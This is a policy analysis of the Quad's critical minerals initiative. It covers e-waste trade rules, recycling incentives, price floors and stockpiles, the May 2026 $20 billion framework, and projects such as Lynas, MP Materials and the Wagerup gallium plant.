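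Within the Quad, trade between the United States and India is the hardest case. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention, and parties may not trade the waste it covers with a non-party unless they have a separate agreement. In *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025*, the Recycled Materials Association, an American trade group, warned that the amendments would significantly restrict where its members could export. A waste agreement among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, provides a legal basis for American trade with Japan and Australia, but not with India, which is not a member.

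| Countries trading scrap | Legal basis for the shipment | What the Quad could simplify |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and Australia | Basel Convention and OECD agreement | Forms and approval times |
| United States with Japan or Australia | OECD agreement and national rules | Differences between national rules |
| India with Japan or Australia | Basel Convention | Forms and approval times |
| United States and India | None without a separate agreement | Little, until they negotiate one |

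The four governments cannot waive consent, because they promised in their May framework to respect their international obligations. They could still use one electronic form and agree on how to describe each type of scrap. They could also approve reliable plants in advance, as OECD members already can, so that officials do not have to investigate the same plant for every new exporter.

### Dumping and unsafe recycling

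The consent rule exists because exporters have long sent worthless or dangerous equipment to poorer countries. About 5.1 million tonnes of used electronics and electronic waste crossed borders in 2019, 65% of it outside official controls, according to *The Global E-waste Monitor 2024*. (Its executive summary gives the year as 2022, but the figure comes from an earlier study of 2019 trade.) Exporters often label broken devices as used goods, which the convention does not cover. Inspectors who examined imports labelled as used goods found that waste made up about a third of the weight in Nigeria and 77% of the items in Tanzania.

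Southeast Asia receives electronic waste mainly from East Asia and North America. People without protective equipment do much of the dismantling. They burn the plastic off cables to expose the copper and soak circuit boards in acid to extract gold. The burning plastic releases dioxins, which are toxic and persist for years. Worldwide, unsafe handling also releases 58 tonnes of mercury a year, and ITU and UNITAR put the total damage to health and the environment at $78 billion in 2022. Recyclers recovered metals worth $28 billion that year.

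A faster procedure for legitimate scrap could also speed up shipments of harmful scrap, especially if officials rely on the exporter's description. As a safeguard, EU rules prohibit exports of electronic waste to countries outside the OECD system and, from January 2027, will require consent even for shipments between EU members. A complete ban like the EU's would be a poor fit for the Quad's plans because it would rule out sending magnets to a safe new plant in India.

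The ministers proposed simpler procedures and firmer enforcement but did not say how shipments would be checked. One workable approach would reserve quick approval for sorted magnets and circuit boards going to named plants, with inspections at departure and arrival. Officials could compare what left the port with what the plant received, which is harder to falsify than a label. Whole computers and mixed scrap would still go through the full procedure.

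Enforcement alone would not give the new plants enough scrap. Informal collectors go door to door and pay cash, and they can outbid a formal recycler because they don't pay to dispose of the toxic waste. ITU and UNITAR recommend bringing these collectors into the official system. A plant could buy whole devices from them, which would move the dangerous work indoors without taking away their income. Somebody would have to cover the added expense, because the plant would need to pay more than the copper and gold are worth to a backyard recycler.

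Many governments make manufacturers pay for collecting and recycling their discarded products, a policy known as extended producer responsibility. Countries with this policy recycle 27% of their electronic waste on average, compared with 10% in countries whose electronic-waste laws don't include it. Richer countries are more likely to have both the policy and good collection systems, so the policy probably accounts for only part of the gap.

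### What $10 million can pay for

If the $10 million from the United States were divided equally among India and the eleven members of ASEAN, each country would get about $830,000. The full $10 million is just over 1% of the roughly $800 million that the German company Aurubis spent on a smelter in the US state of Georgia. The smelter opened in 2025 and can process 180,000 tonnes of circuit boards, cable and other scrap a year. The American commitment is also less than the $25 million that the Canadian company Cyclic Materials budgeted for a small rare-earth recycling plant in Ontario, designed to take in 500 tonnes of magnet-rich material a year.

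The money could achieve much more if it were spent on collection points, dismantling workshops and training. Hand dismantling is affordable in India and Southeast Asia. Magnets are easiest to recover at this step, though a refinery would then have to process them.

India has committed far more to recycling on its own. In September 2025 its cabinet approved incentives of Rs 1,500 crore (15 billion rupees, or about $170 million at the time) for companies that recover critical minerals from electronic waste, batteries and other scrap. A large company can receive up to Rs 50 crore, or nearly $6 million, so two large Indian recyclers could together get more than the United States has offered to twelve countries. The scheme is part of a national minerals programme, and IANS's *Why Quad must back India in setting up industrial base* (2026) gives the programme's budget as Rs 16,300 crore. IANS also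 reported the complaint that the Quad's May framework sets aside no specific money for processing projects in India.

India's incentives sensibly reward companies that extract the minerals, not those that only shred batteries into a mixed powder and sell it. The government hopes to recover 40,000 tonnes of critical minerals a year, but much of that would probably be lithium, nickel and cobalt from batteries, which would do little to help factories that are short of dysprosium.

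India's rules for manufacturers are less helpful. Since 2023, companies that sell electronics there have had to buy certificates from recyclers to show they have met their recycling targets. In the first phase, recyclers could earn certificates for gold, copper, aluminum and iron, the metals they already had a reason to recover, but not for neodymium or gallium. The government also set a minimum price for manufacturers to pay recyclers, Rs 22 (about 25 US cents) a kilogram for consumer electronics. Samsung and LG sued over the policy in 2025, arguing that it would raise their costs.

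## Financing mines and refineries outside China

Recycled magnets and newly mined ore both have to be refined, and investors outside China have been slow to build refineries. The Quad countries still get 55% to 80% of their imports of key minerals, batteries and magnets from China, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Operationalising the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026). The centre, which is at the University of Sydney, wrote the report after a February workshop it held with the US State Department.

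### Why private money has not been enough

A typical investor expects a return of at least 15% from an ordinary iron ore or gold mine, according to the United States Studies Centre. Investors want a higher return from a critical minerals project because the market is small, prices are volatile and there are few potential customers.

Long waits before the first sale make such returns hard to reach. To earn 15% a year, investors need about $2 back for each dollar spent five years before the first sale, and about $4 for each dollar spent ten years before. New mines often take more than ten years from discovery to production. Refineries are quicker to build but slow to get working properly. MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, started separating neodymium and praseodymium there in 2023 and still produced less than half of its target in 2025.

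Investors in many critical minerals cannot easily protect themselves against a fall in price. A copper miner can sell futures contracts on an exchange to fix the price of its output in advance. Many critical minerals have no futures contracts, and sellers often set prices by private formulas.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a refinery that makes 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide a year. Running it costs $50 a kilogram, or $250 million a year. To earn 15% a year on its investment, the company needs another $150 million, or $30 a kilogram, so it needs a price of $80. These figures are invented and ignore taxes and wear. The table shows what happens at different prices, first without help and then with a price floor, a minimum price the state guarantees.

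| Market price per kg | Return without a floor | State's yearly payment with an $80 floor | Return with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 20% | Nothing | 20% |
| $80 | 15% | Nothing | 15% |
| $60 | 5% | $100 million | 15% |
| $45 | Loss of $25 million a year | $175 million | 15% |

At $90 the refinery looks like a good investment. But once the company has spent its billion dollars, it cannot get the money back, and a much larger rival can then let the price fall to $60. The refinery would keep running, since it would still earn $50 million a year more than it costs to operate, but nobody who had foreseen a $60 price would have built it. Idle capacity like China's in gallium can deter investors even if the rival never cuts its price.

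This happened to Molycorp, the previous owner of Mountain Pass. It borrowed heavily to rebuild the site after rare-earth prices soared in 2010 and 2011. By 2015, prices had fallen by more than 80% from their peak, and the company filed for bankruptcy that year with about $1.7 billion of debt. Cheap Chinese supply and technical problems at its plant both contributed to the failure.

Participants in the Sydney workshop blamed subsidised Chinese production for artificially low prices. It is much harder to show that Beijing lowers prices to ruin particular competitors. Chinese companies have lost money in the same slumps, and ordinary overcapacity would produce the same prices, which affect an investor in much the same way whatever the motive.

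Refineries outside China also have trouble finding technology and customers. According to a study cited by the United States Studies Centre, China has almost 60% of patents on rare-earth production and 40 researchers in the field for every American one. Banks want to see long-term orders before they lend to a refinery, but magnet makers want the refinery to be working before they order from it.

Workshop participants said that Western manufacturers were increasingly willing to pay extra for secure supplies. Few are probably willing to sign ten-year contracts at the higher price yet, because governments would hardly need to offer a price floor if many were.

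### What a price floor costs, and what stockpiles add

With a price floor, the refinery sells at the market price and the state pays it the difference between that price and the floor. In the example, if the market price is $60, the state pays $20 on each of 5 million kilograms. The state's cost rises as the market price falls, which is when private lenders would otherwise pull out.

The main real example is the Pentagon's July 2025 deal with MP Materials. The Pentagon promised the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, when the market price was about $60. It also bought $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed buyers for every magnet from a planned factory. If the market price were $50 below the guaranteed price, the Pentagon would pay about $304 million a year at the company's target output of 6,075 tonnes. In return, once the factory is running,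 the Pentagon receives 30% of any income from prices above $110.

Chinese producers have a great deal of influence over the market price, and so over how much the United States pays. They refine about 80,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year. If they cut their prices by $10 a kilogram, they would lose $800 million in revenue and add $61 million to the Pentagon's costs. A price cut would therefore be a poor way to hurt the American budget, although China as a whole would lose less than $800 million because much of the saving would go to its own magnet makers.

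A government can also shift the cost from taxpayers to buyers by setting a reference price and charging a tariff on imports priced below it. US Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading zone of this kind in February 2026. With a reference price of $110 a kilogram and a market price of $60, the tariff would be $50. An electric car with 1.5 kilograms of magnets contains about 0.45 kilograms of rare earths, so it would cost about $22 more to make. The increase would be negligible for a carmaker but significant for a magnet factory, which would lose its customers to Chinese competitors unless the tariff also covered imported magnets and motors.

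Stockpiles help manufacturers get through a temporary shortage and can give producers a customer in a slump, but they don't create a new source of supply. In February 2026, the US government announced Project Vault, a stockpile for manufacturers financed by a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) and nearly $2 billion of private money. Australia has set aside A$1.2 billion for a strategic reserve.

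A stockpile for military use alone could be much cheaper. The munitions fired in the first 36 hours of this year's Iran conflict contained 5 kilograms of gallium, almost 100 kilograms of rare earths and over 11 tonnes of tungsten, according to the United States Studies Centre. At the 2025 import price, the gallium was worth under $3,000. Civilian factories use far more of these minerals, so most of the expense of a large reserve comes from supplying them.

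The centre suggests that the Quad members let one another buy from their stockpiles, much as members of the International Energy Agency coordinate their oil stocks. This would be cheaper than building four complete reserves, provided each government trusted the others to sell in a crisis. They would have to agree the terms beforehand, because a government whose own factories were about to close would have good reason to refuse to sell.

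### The framework and the $20 billion

The Quad's Critical Minerals Initiative Framework of May 2026 contains most of these ideas in a weaker form. In the published text, the four governments said they meant to raise "up to $20 billion" in "support" from public and private sources, counting both existing and new efforts.

The Quad countries listed most of the usual instruments of public finance. A government can lend to a project, buy shares in it, subsidise it, insure it or guarantee its bank loans. It can also arrange offtake, a buyer's commitment to take a project's future output. The countries also promised to share good practice on permits, cooperate on geological mapping and strengthen their powers to review mineral deals that threaten national security. Such powers would let a government block the sale of a mine to an unwelcome buyer.

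The four governments made their vaguest promise on prices, although price risk deters investors more than any other risk. They agreed only to consider "the feasibility of coordinated measures", such as price mechanisms and "high standards marketplaces", where buyers would pay for minerals produced to certain standards.

A project qualifies if it fills a gap in supply and has a "Quad nexus", which means that it is in a Quad country, belongs to a company based in one, or supplies a Quad market. This test is broad enough that it would include an American company's plan to mine tungsten in Kazakhstan or a Congolese mine that sold its cobalt to Japan.

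The four governments have not pooled the $20 billion in a fund, and none has said how much it will contribute, how much it expects from companies or how much of the total is new. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) gives sums for several other Quad projects, including more than $25 million for energy technology supply chains, but none for the minerals framework. At the press conference in New Delhi, Rubio said the framework "will guide each of us", according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Media address, Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). That wording fits four separate budgets better than a common one.

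Some later accounts make the promise sound firmer. Hilotin leaves out "up to". Asia Business Daily's *'Quad Targets China,' Direct Hit on South China Sea Dispute* keeps "up to" and mentions existing programmes, but replaces "support" with "funding". That change matters because support can include guarantees. If a government guarantees a $1 billion loan and the borrower repays it, the government may count $1 billion of support after paying only its own administrative costs.

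The four governments could nominally reach $20 billion without any new money. Project Vault is worth nearly $12 billion, and the joint projects that the United States and Australia announced in October 2025 are worth $8.5 billion. Both predate the framework, and together they total just over $20 billion. The governments have not said whether they count either toward the $20 billion. A useful account of the framework would list each project, its funders and the date of each commitment.

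### The export credit agencies' meeting in Tokyo

The Quad's export credit agencies were due to meet in Tokyo on November 18, 2026, the day after the leaders' summit. These public bodies lend money or sell insurance to support their countries' trade. The four are Export Finance Australia, India's ECGC, Japan's Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI) and the United States' EXIM. In 2024 they signed a memorandum on cooperation in areas such as supply chain resilience, technology and energy.

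The Tokyo meeting was the only dated step on finance in the Atlanta release. No loan, guarantee or joint minerals project from it appears to have become public by early December, so it has not visibly added to the $20 billion. Some may still follow, because financing agencies can spend months checking a project before they approve it.

Two of the agencies, NEXI and Export Finance Australia, signed a reinsurance deal in Tokyo on March 13 to support joint business by Japanese and Australian companies and their exports to third countries (Musselwhite, 2026). For example, if companies from both countries sold $100 million of refining equipment to a plant in Vietnam, with $60 million of it coming from Japan, NEXI could insure the whole sale and pass $40 million of the risk to Export Finance Australia. The companies would deal with only one insurer. If the plant failed to pay, NEXI would settle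 the claim and recover 40% of it from the Australian agency.

This protects the seller or the bank against an unpaid bill, but it doesn't protect the refinery against low prices. If the market collapsed and the refinery could not repay a guaranteed loan, the agency would bear much of the loss. Agencies therefore have good reason to ask for long-term buyers or a price floor first. The United States Studies Centre wants them to go well beyond insurance by matching producers with customers and acting as buyers of last resort when demand is weak.

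### Four projects

Lynas runs the most advanced of the projects with Quad backing. It mines at Mount Weld in Western Australia, does some of the processing at Kalgoorlie, and separates rare earths at a plant in Malaysia that opened in 2012. It can make about 10,500 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide a year and produced about 6,600 in the year to June 2025. It began separating dysprosium in May 2025 and terbium a month later, becoming the first commercial producer of separated heavy rare earths outside China in many years. Japan's state minerals agency, JOGMEC, and the trading company Sojitz lent Lynas $250 million in 2011 and invested A$200 million in 2023. In return for the 2023 investment, Japan gets up to 65% of the dysprosium and terbium from Mount Weld. The United States Studies Centre calls Lynas's supply chain from Australia to Japan the only complete one for heavy rare-earth magnets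 outside China.

MP Materials is trying to carry out nearly every step from mining to magnet-making in the United States. It produced roughly 2,600 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide at Mountain Pass in 2025 and has started making metal and magnets at Fort Worth in Texas. The Pentagon lent it $150 million for a line to separate heavy rare earths. The company planned to start the line in mid-2026 and designed it to produce about 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year. The ore at Mountain Pass contains very little of either, so MP will need material from other mines to run the line at capacity. A second magnet factory, also in Texas, is due to open in 2028 and bring the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year.

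The gallium project would recover the metal at Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia. Alcoa agreed to develop it with Sojitz and JOGMEC in August 2025, and the American and Australian governments joined that October. Its planned capacity is 100 tonnes a year, more than a tenth of the world's primary output in 2025. The partners hoped to start production by the end of 2026. In July the United States Studies Centre still described the project as a recent partnership and said the metal had buyers in Japan.

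India's magnet programme is the least advanced. IREL, the state-owned miner, opened a plant in Visakhapatnam in 2023, but the plant can make only 3 tonnes of samarium-cobalt magnets a year. In November 2025 the cabinet approved Rs 7,280 crore (about $800 million) for up to five companies to build factories for neodymium magnets, with a total capacity of 6,000 tonnes. The selected companies will have two years to build, so large-scale production before 2028 is unlikely. IREL can supply enough neodymium and praseodymium for perhaps 1,500 tonnes of magnets. Unless it expands, the factories will have to buy the rest abroad, possibly from China.

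| Project | Product | Yearly capacity | Main public backers | Start | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | Neodymium-praseodymium oxide; some heavy rare earths | 10,500 tonnes of the light oxide | Japan, Australia | 2012; heavy rare earths in 2025 | Operating below capacity |
| MP Materials, United States | Oxide, heavy rare earths and magnets | 6,075 tonnes of light oxide, 200 of heavy, 10,000 of magnets | United States | Light oxide in 2023; second magnet factory due in 2028 | Partly operating |
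| Wagerup, Australia | Gallium | 100 tonnes | Japan, United States, Australia | Planned for late 2026 | In development in July 2026 |
| Indian magnet factories | Neodymium magnets | 6,000 tonnes | India | Around 2028 at the earliest | Planned |

### How much of the Quad's demand they would meet

The four governments publish no combined figure for their demand, so any comparison is rough. In New Delhi, Rubio said the Quad countries account for about a third of the world's economic output. If they also use about a third of the world's magnet rare earths, including those inside imported cars and machines, they need 30,000 of the 90,000 tonnes used worldwide each year. Dysprosium and terbium probably make up about 3% of the Quad's share, or 900 tonnes. The same method gives 300 tonnes for gallium and 100,000 tonnes for finished magnets, which are about 30% rare earth.

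The table's entry for Lynas's heavy rare earths is based on an assumed 75 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year. Lynas's first separation line can take 1,500 tonnes of mixed material, of which these two metals are a small part.

| Product | Planned capacity of the four projects | Rough Quad demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 16,575 tonnes | 29,000 tonnes | 57% |
| Dysprosium and terbium | 275 tonnes | 900 tonnes | 31% |
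| Gallium | 100 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 33% |
| Finished magnets, new factories only | 16,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 16% |

Output in 2025 was much lower. Lynas and MP together made about 9,200 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, roughly a third of the estimated demand, and some of it went to buyers outside the Quad. The gallium share is the least certain. American companies use only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, but Japan makes a lot of the world's gallium-based chip materials, so it must use far more than its share of world output would suggest.

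Magnet making is the weakest point, even allowing for Japan's existing factories, which the table leaves out. The new American and Indian factories would need about 4,800 tonnes of rare earths a year, less than a third of what Lynas and MP plan to refine. Much of the rest would have to go to magnet makers in Japan or outside the Quad. Unless more magnet factories are built, the new refineries could compete for the same few customers, which would push down the price that governments are paying to support.

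None of the four projects produces germanium or tungsten, the mineral whose loss could stop advanced chip production soonest. None produces yttrium yet either, although Lynas plans to add it. The projects fit the needs of carmakers and armies better than those of AI companies.

### Where the coalitions overlap

The Quad countries belong to several mineral groups, most of which Washington started within the past 14 months.

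| Arrangement | Participants | Purpose | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Australia framework, October 2025 | Two | Joint projects and ways to support prices | At least $1 billion from each in six months; $8.5 billion project list |
| US–Japan framework, October 2025 | Two | Joint projects and stockpiles | No total |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | The Quad and others | Supply chains for AI, chips and minerals | No common fund |
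| FORGE, February 2026 | A wider US-led coalition | Preferential trade and investment in minerals | No common fund |
| US–India framework, May 2026 | Two | Critical minerals and rare earths | No total reported |
| Quad framework, May 2026 | Four | Mining, processing and recycling | Up to $20 billion, new and existing |

The Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE) began at a meeting in Washington that 54 countries and the EU attended, Hilotin reported. Attending did not make them all members, and the United States was still recruiting G20 countries in October, according to Shalal.

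Pax Silica has the most overlap with the Quad. All four Quad members belong to it, and Jaishankar thinks it has absorbed much of the Quad's former work on technology. NE Global's *Australia, India, Japan, and U.S. tackle Indo-Pacific challenges* reports that the ministers' May statement welcomed a deeper partnership "from critical minerals and advanced manufacturing to compute", which could almost describe Pax Silica. Pax Silica also includes countries, such as South Korea, that the Quad would need in its search for chip chokepoints.

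The gallium project shows how little the Quad has contributed to finance so far. Three Quad members back the project, but they arranged it through company agreements and the US–Australia deal, months before the Quad framework existed. Governments could announce many more projects arranged this way and call them Quad achievements.

The Quad could add joint planning with India. The US–Australia and US–Japan deals leave India out, and FORGE is too large to decide which country should build which plant. Suppose a refinery in Australia needs orders for 5,000 tonnes a year before banks will lend to it. If Japanese buyers commit to 2,500 tonnes, Americans to 1,500 and Indians to 1,000, the refinery can go ahead, though no single country's orders would have been enough. The United States Studies Centre proposes pooling demand in this way, after a joint study of what each member can already do. The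 centre held its February workshop before the ministers announced the framework, and has not yet published the outcome of a second workshop planned for October. The four governments have not announced such a pool.

### Cost, pollution and rivalry

Critics of price floors can argue that the American one is bad insurance, judged on neodymium alone. At $304 million a year, it costs nearly as much as the $383 million the US economy would lose in a one-year Chinese halt in neodymium exports, according to the US Geological Survey's model, and a complete halt is unlikely every year. The best reply is that the Pentagon is also getting magnets and a production line for dysprosium, whose loss would cost $1.6 billion by the model's estimate. The model also covers only lost output, not the military consequences of running out of missiles. And if the market price rises to $110, the floor costs nothing.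 These arguments are reasonable for one company making magnets for the armed forces, but weaker for dozens of minerals. The United States Studies Centre, which favours floors, admits that the Quad is unlikely to find the money for all its proposals.

A price floor also has to stay in force after the politicians who approved it leave office. Hilotin cites a Bloomberg report that Trump-backed minerals deals have come under growing pressure since the midterm elections. If investors expect a later government to break the contract, they will treat a ten-year guarantee as a much shorter one.

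Critics' concerns about pollution have precedent. Residents near Lynas's Malaysian plant have protested for more than a decade about its waste, which contains radioactive thorium, and regulators have attached conditions on the waste to the plant's licences. Lynas moved part of the process that creates the waste to Kalgoorlie, which helped the Malaysian residents, but the thorium still needs to be disposed of. When governments promise faster permits, people living near new plants have good reason to ask which checks will be dropped. The usual reply is that the alternative is refining in China under looser rules. That is a fair point about global pollution, but it offers little comfort to people living next to a new waste pond. Gallium is an easier case because the Wagerup refinery would extract it from liquid already circulating there, without a new mine.

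The main risk of having several forums is double counting, since governments can report the same loan under a bilateral deal, the Quad framework and Pax Silica. India and Japan may also find it hard to keep up, because they have fewer officials working on minerals than Washington has. Otherwise, the number of forums is less of a problem than it seems, because ministers can attend several meetings and a project needs only one of them to produce a contract.

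Rivalry over plants is more serious. Lynas had a Pentagon contract worth about $258 million to build a refinery in Seadrift, Texas. In August 2025, weeks after the Pentagon's deal with MP, Lynas said it was uncertain whether the plant would go ahead. The project already had trouble with wastewater permits and costs, but the American price floor for MP also leaves Lynas, its Australian competitor, selling at the market price unless it gets similar terms. India and Japan are also in dispute over IREL, which India reportedly asked in 2025 to stop supplying Japan, though the United States Studies Centre describes the two countries as building a second supply chain through the company.

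The centre proposes letting members share some of their subsidies. The United States could, for example, extend a manufacturing tax credit to American carmakers that buy rare earths from Japan. This would help Japanese refiners sell to American factories, but Congress would have to spend American tax money on jobs in Japan. Each government wants secure supplies, but also wants the refineries and their jobs in its own country. The framework allows for this by giving "due regard for each partner's domestic policies and priorities", so any member can support the Quad's aims and still outbid the others for new plants.
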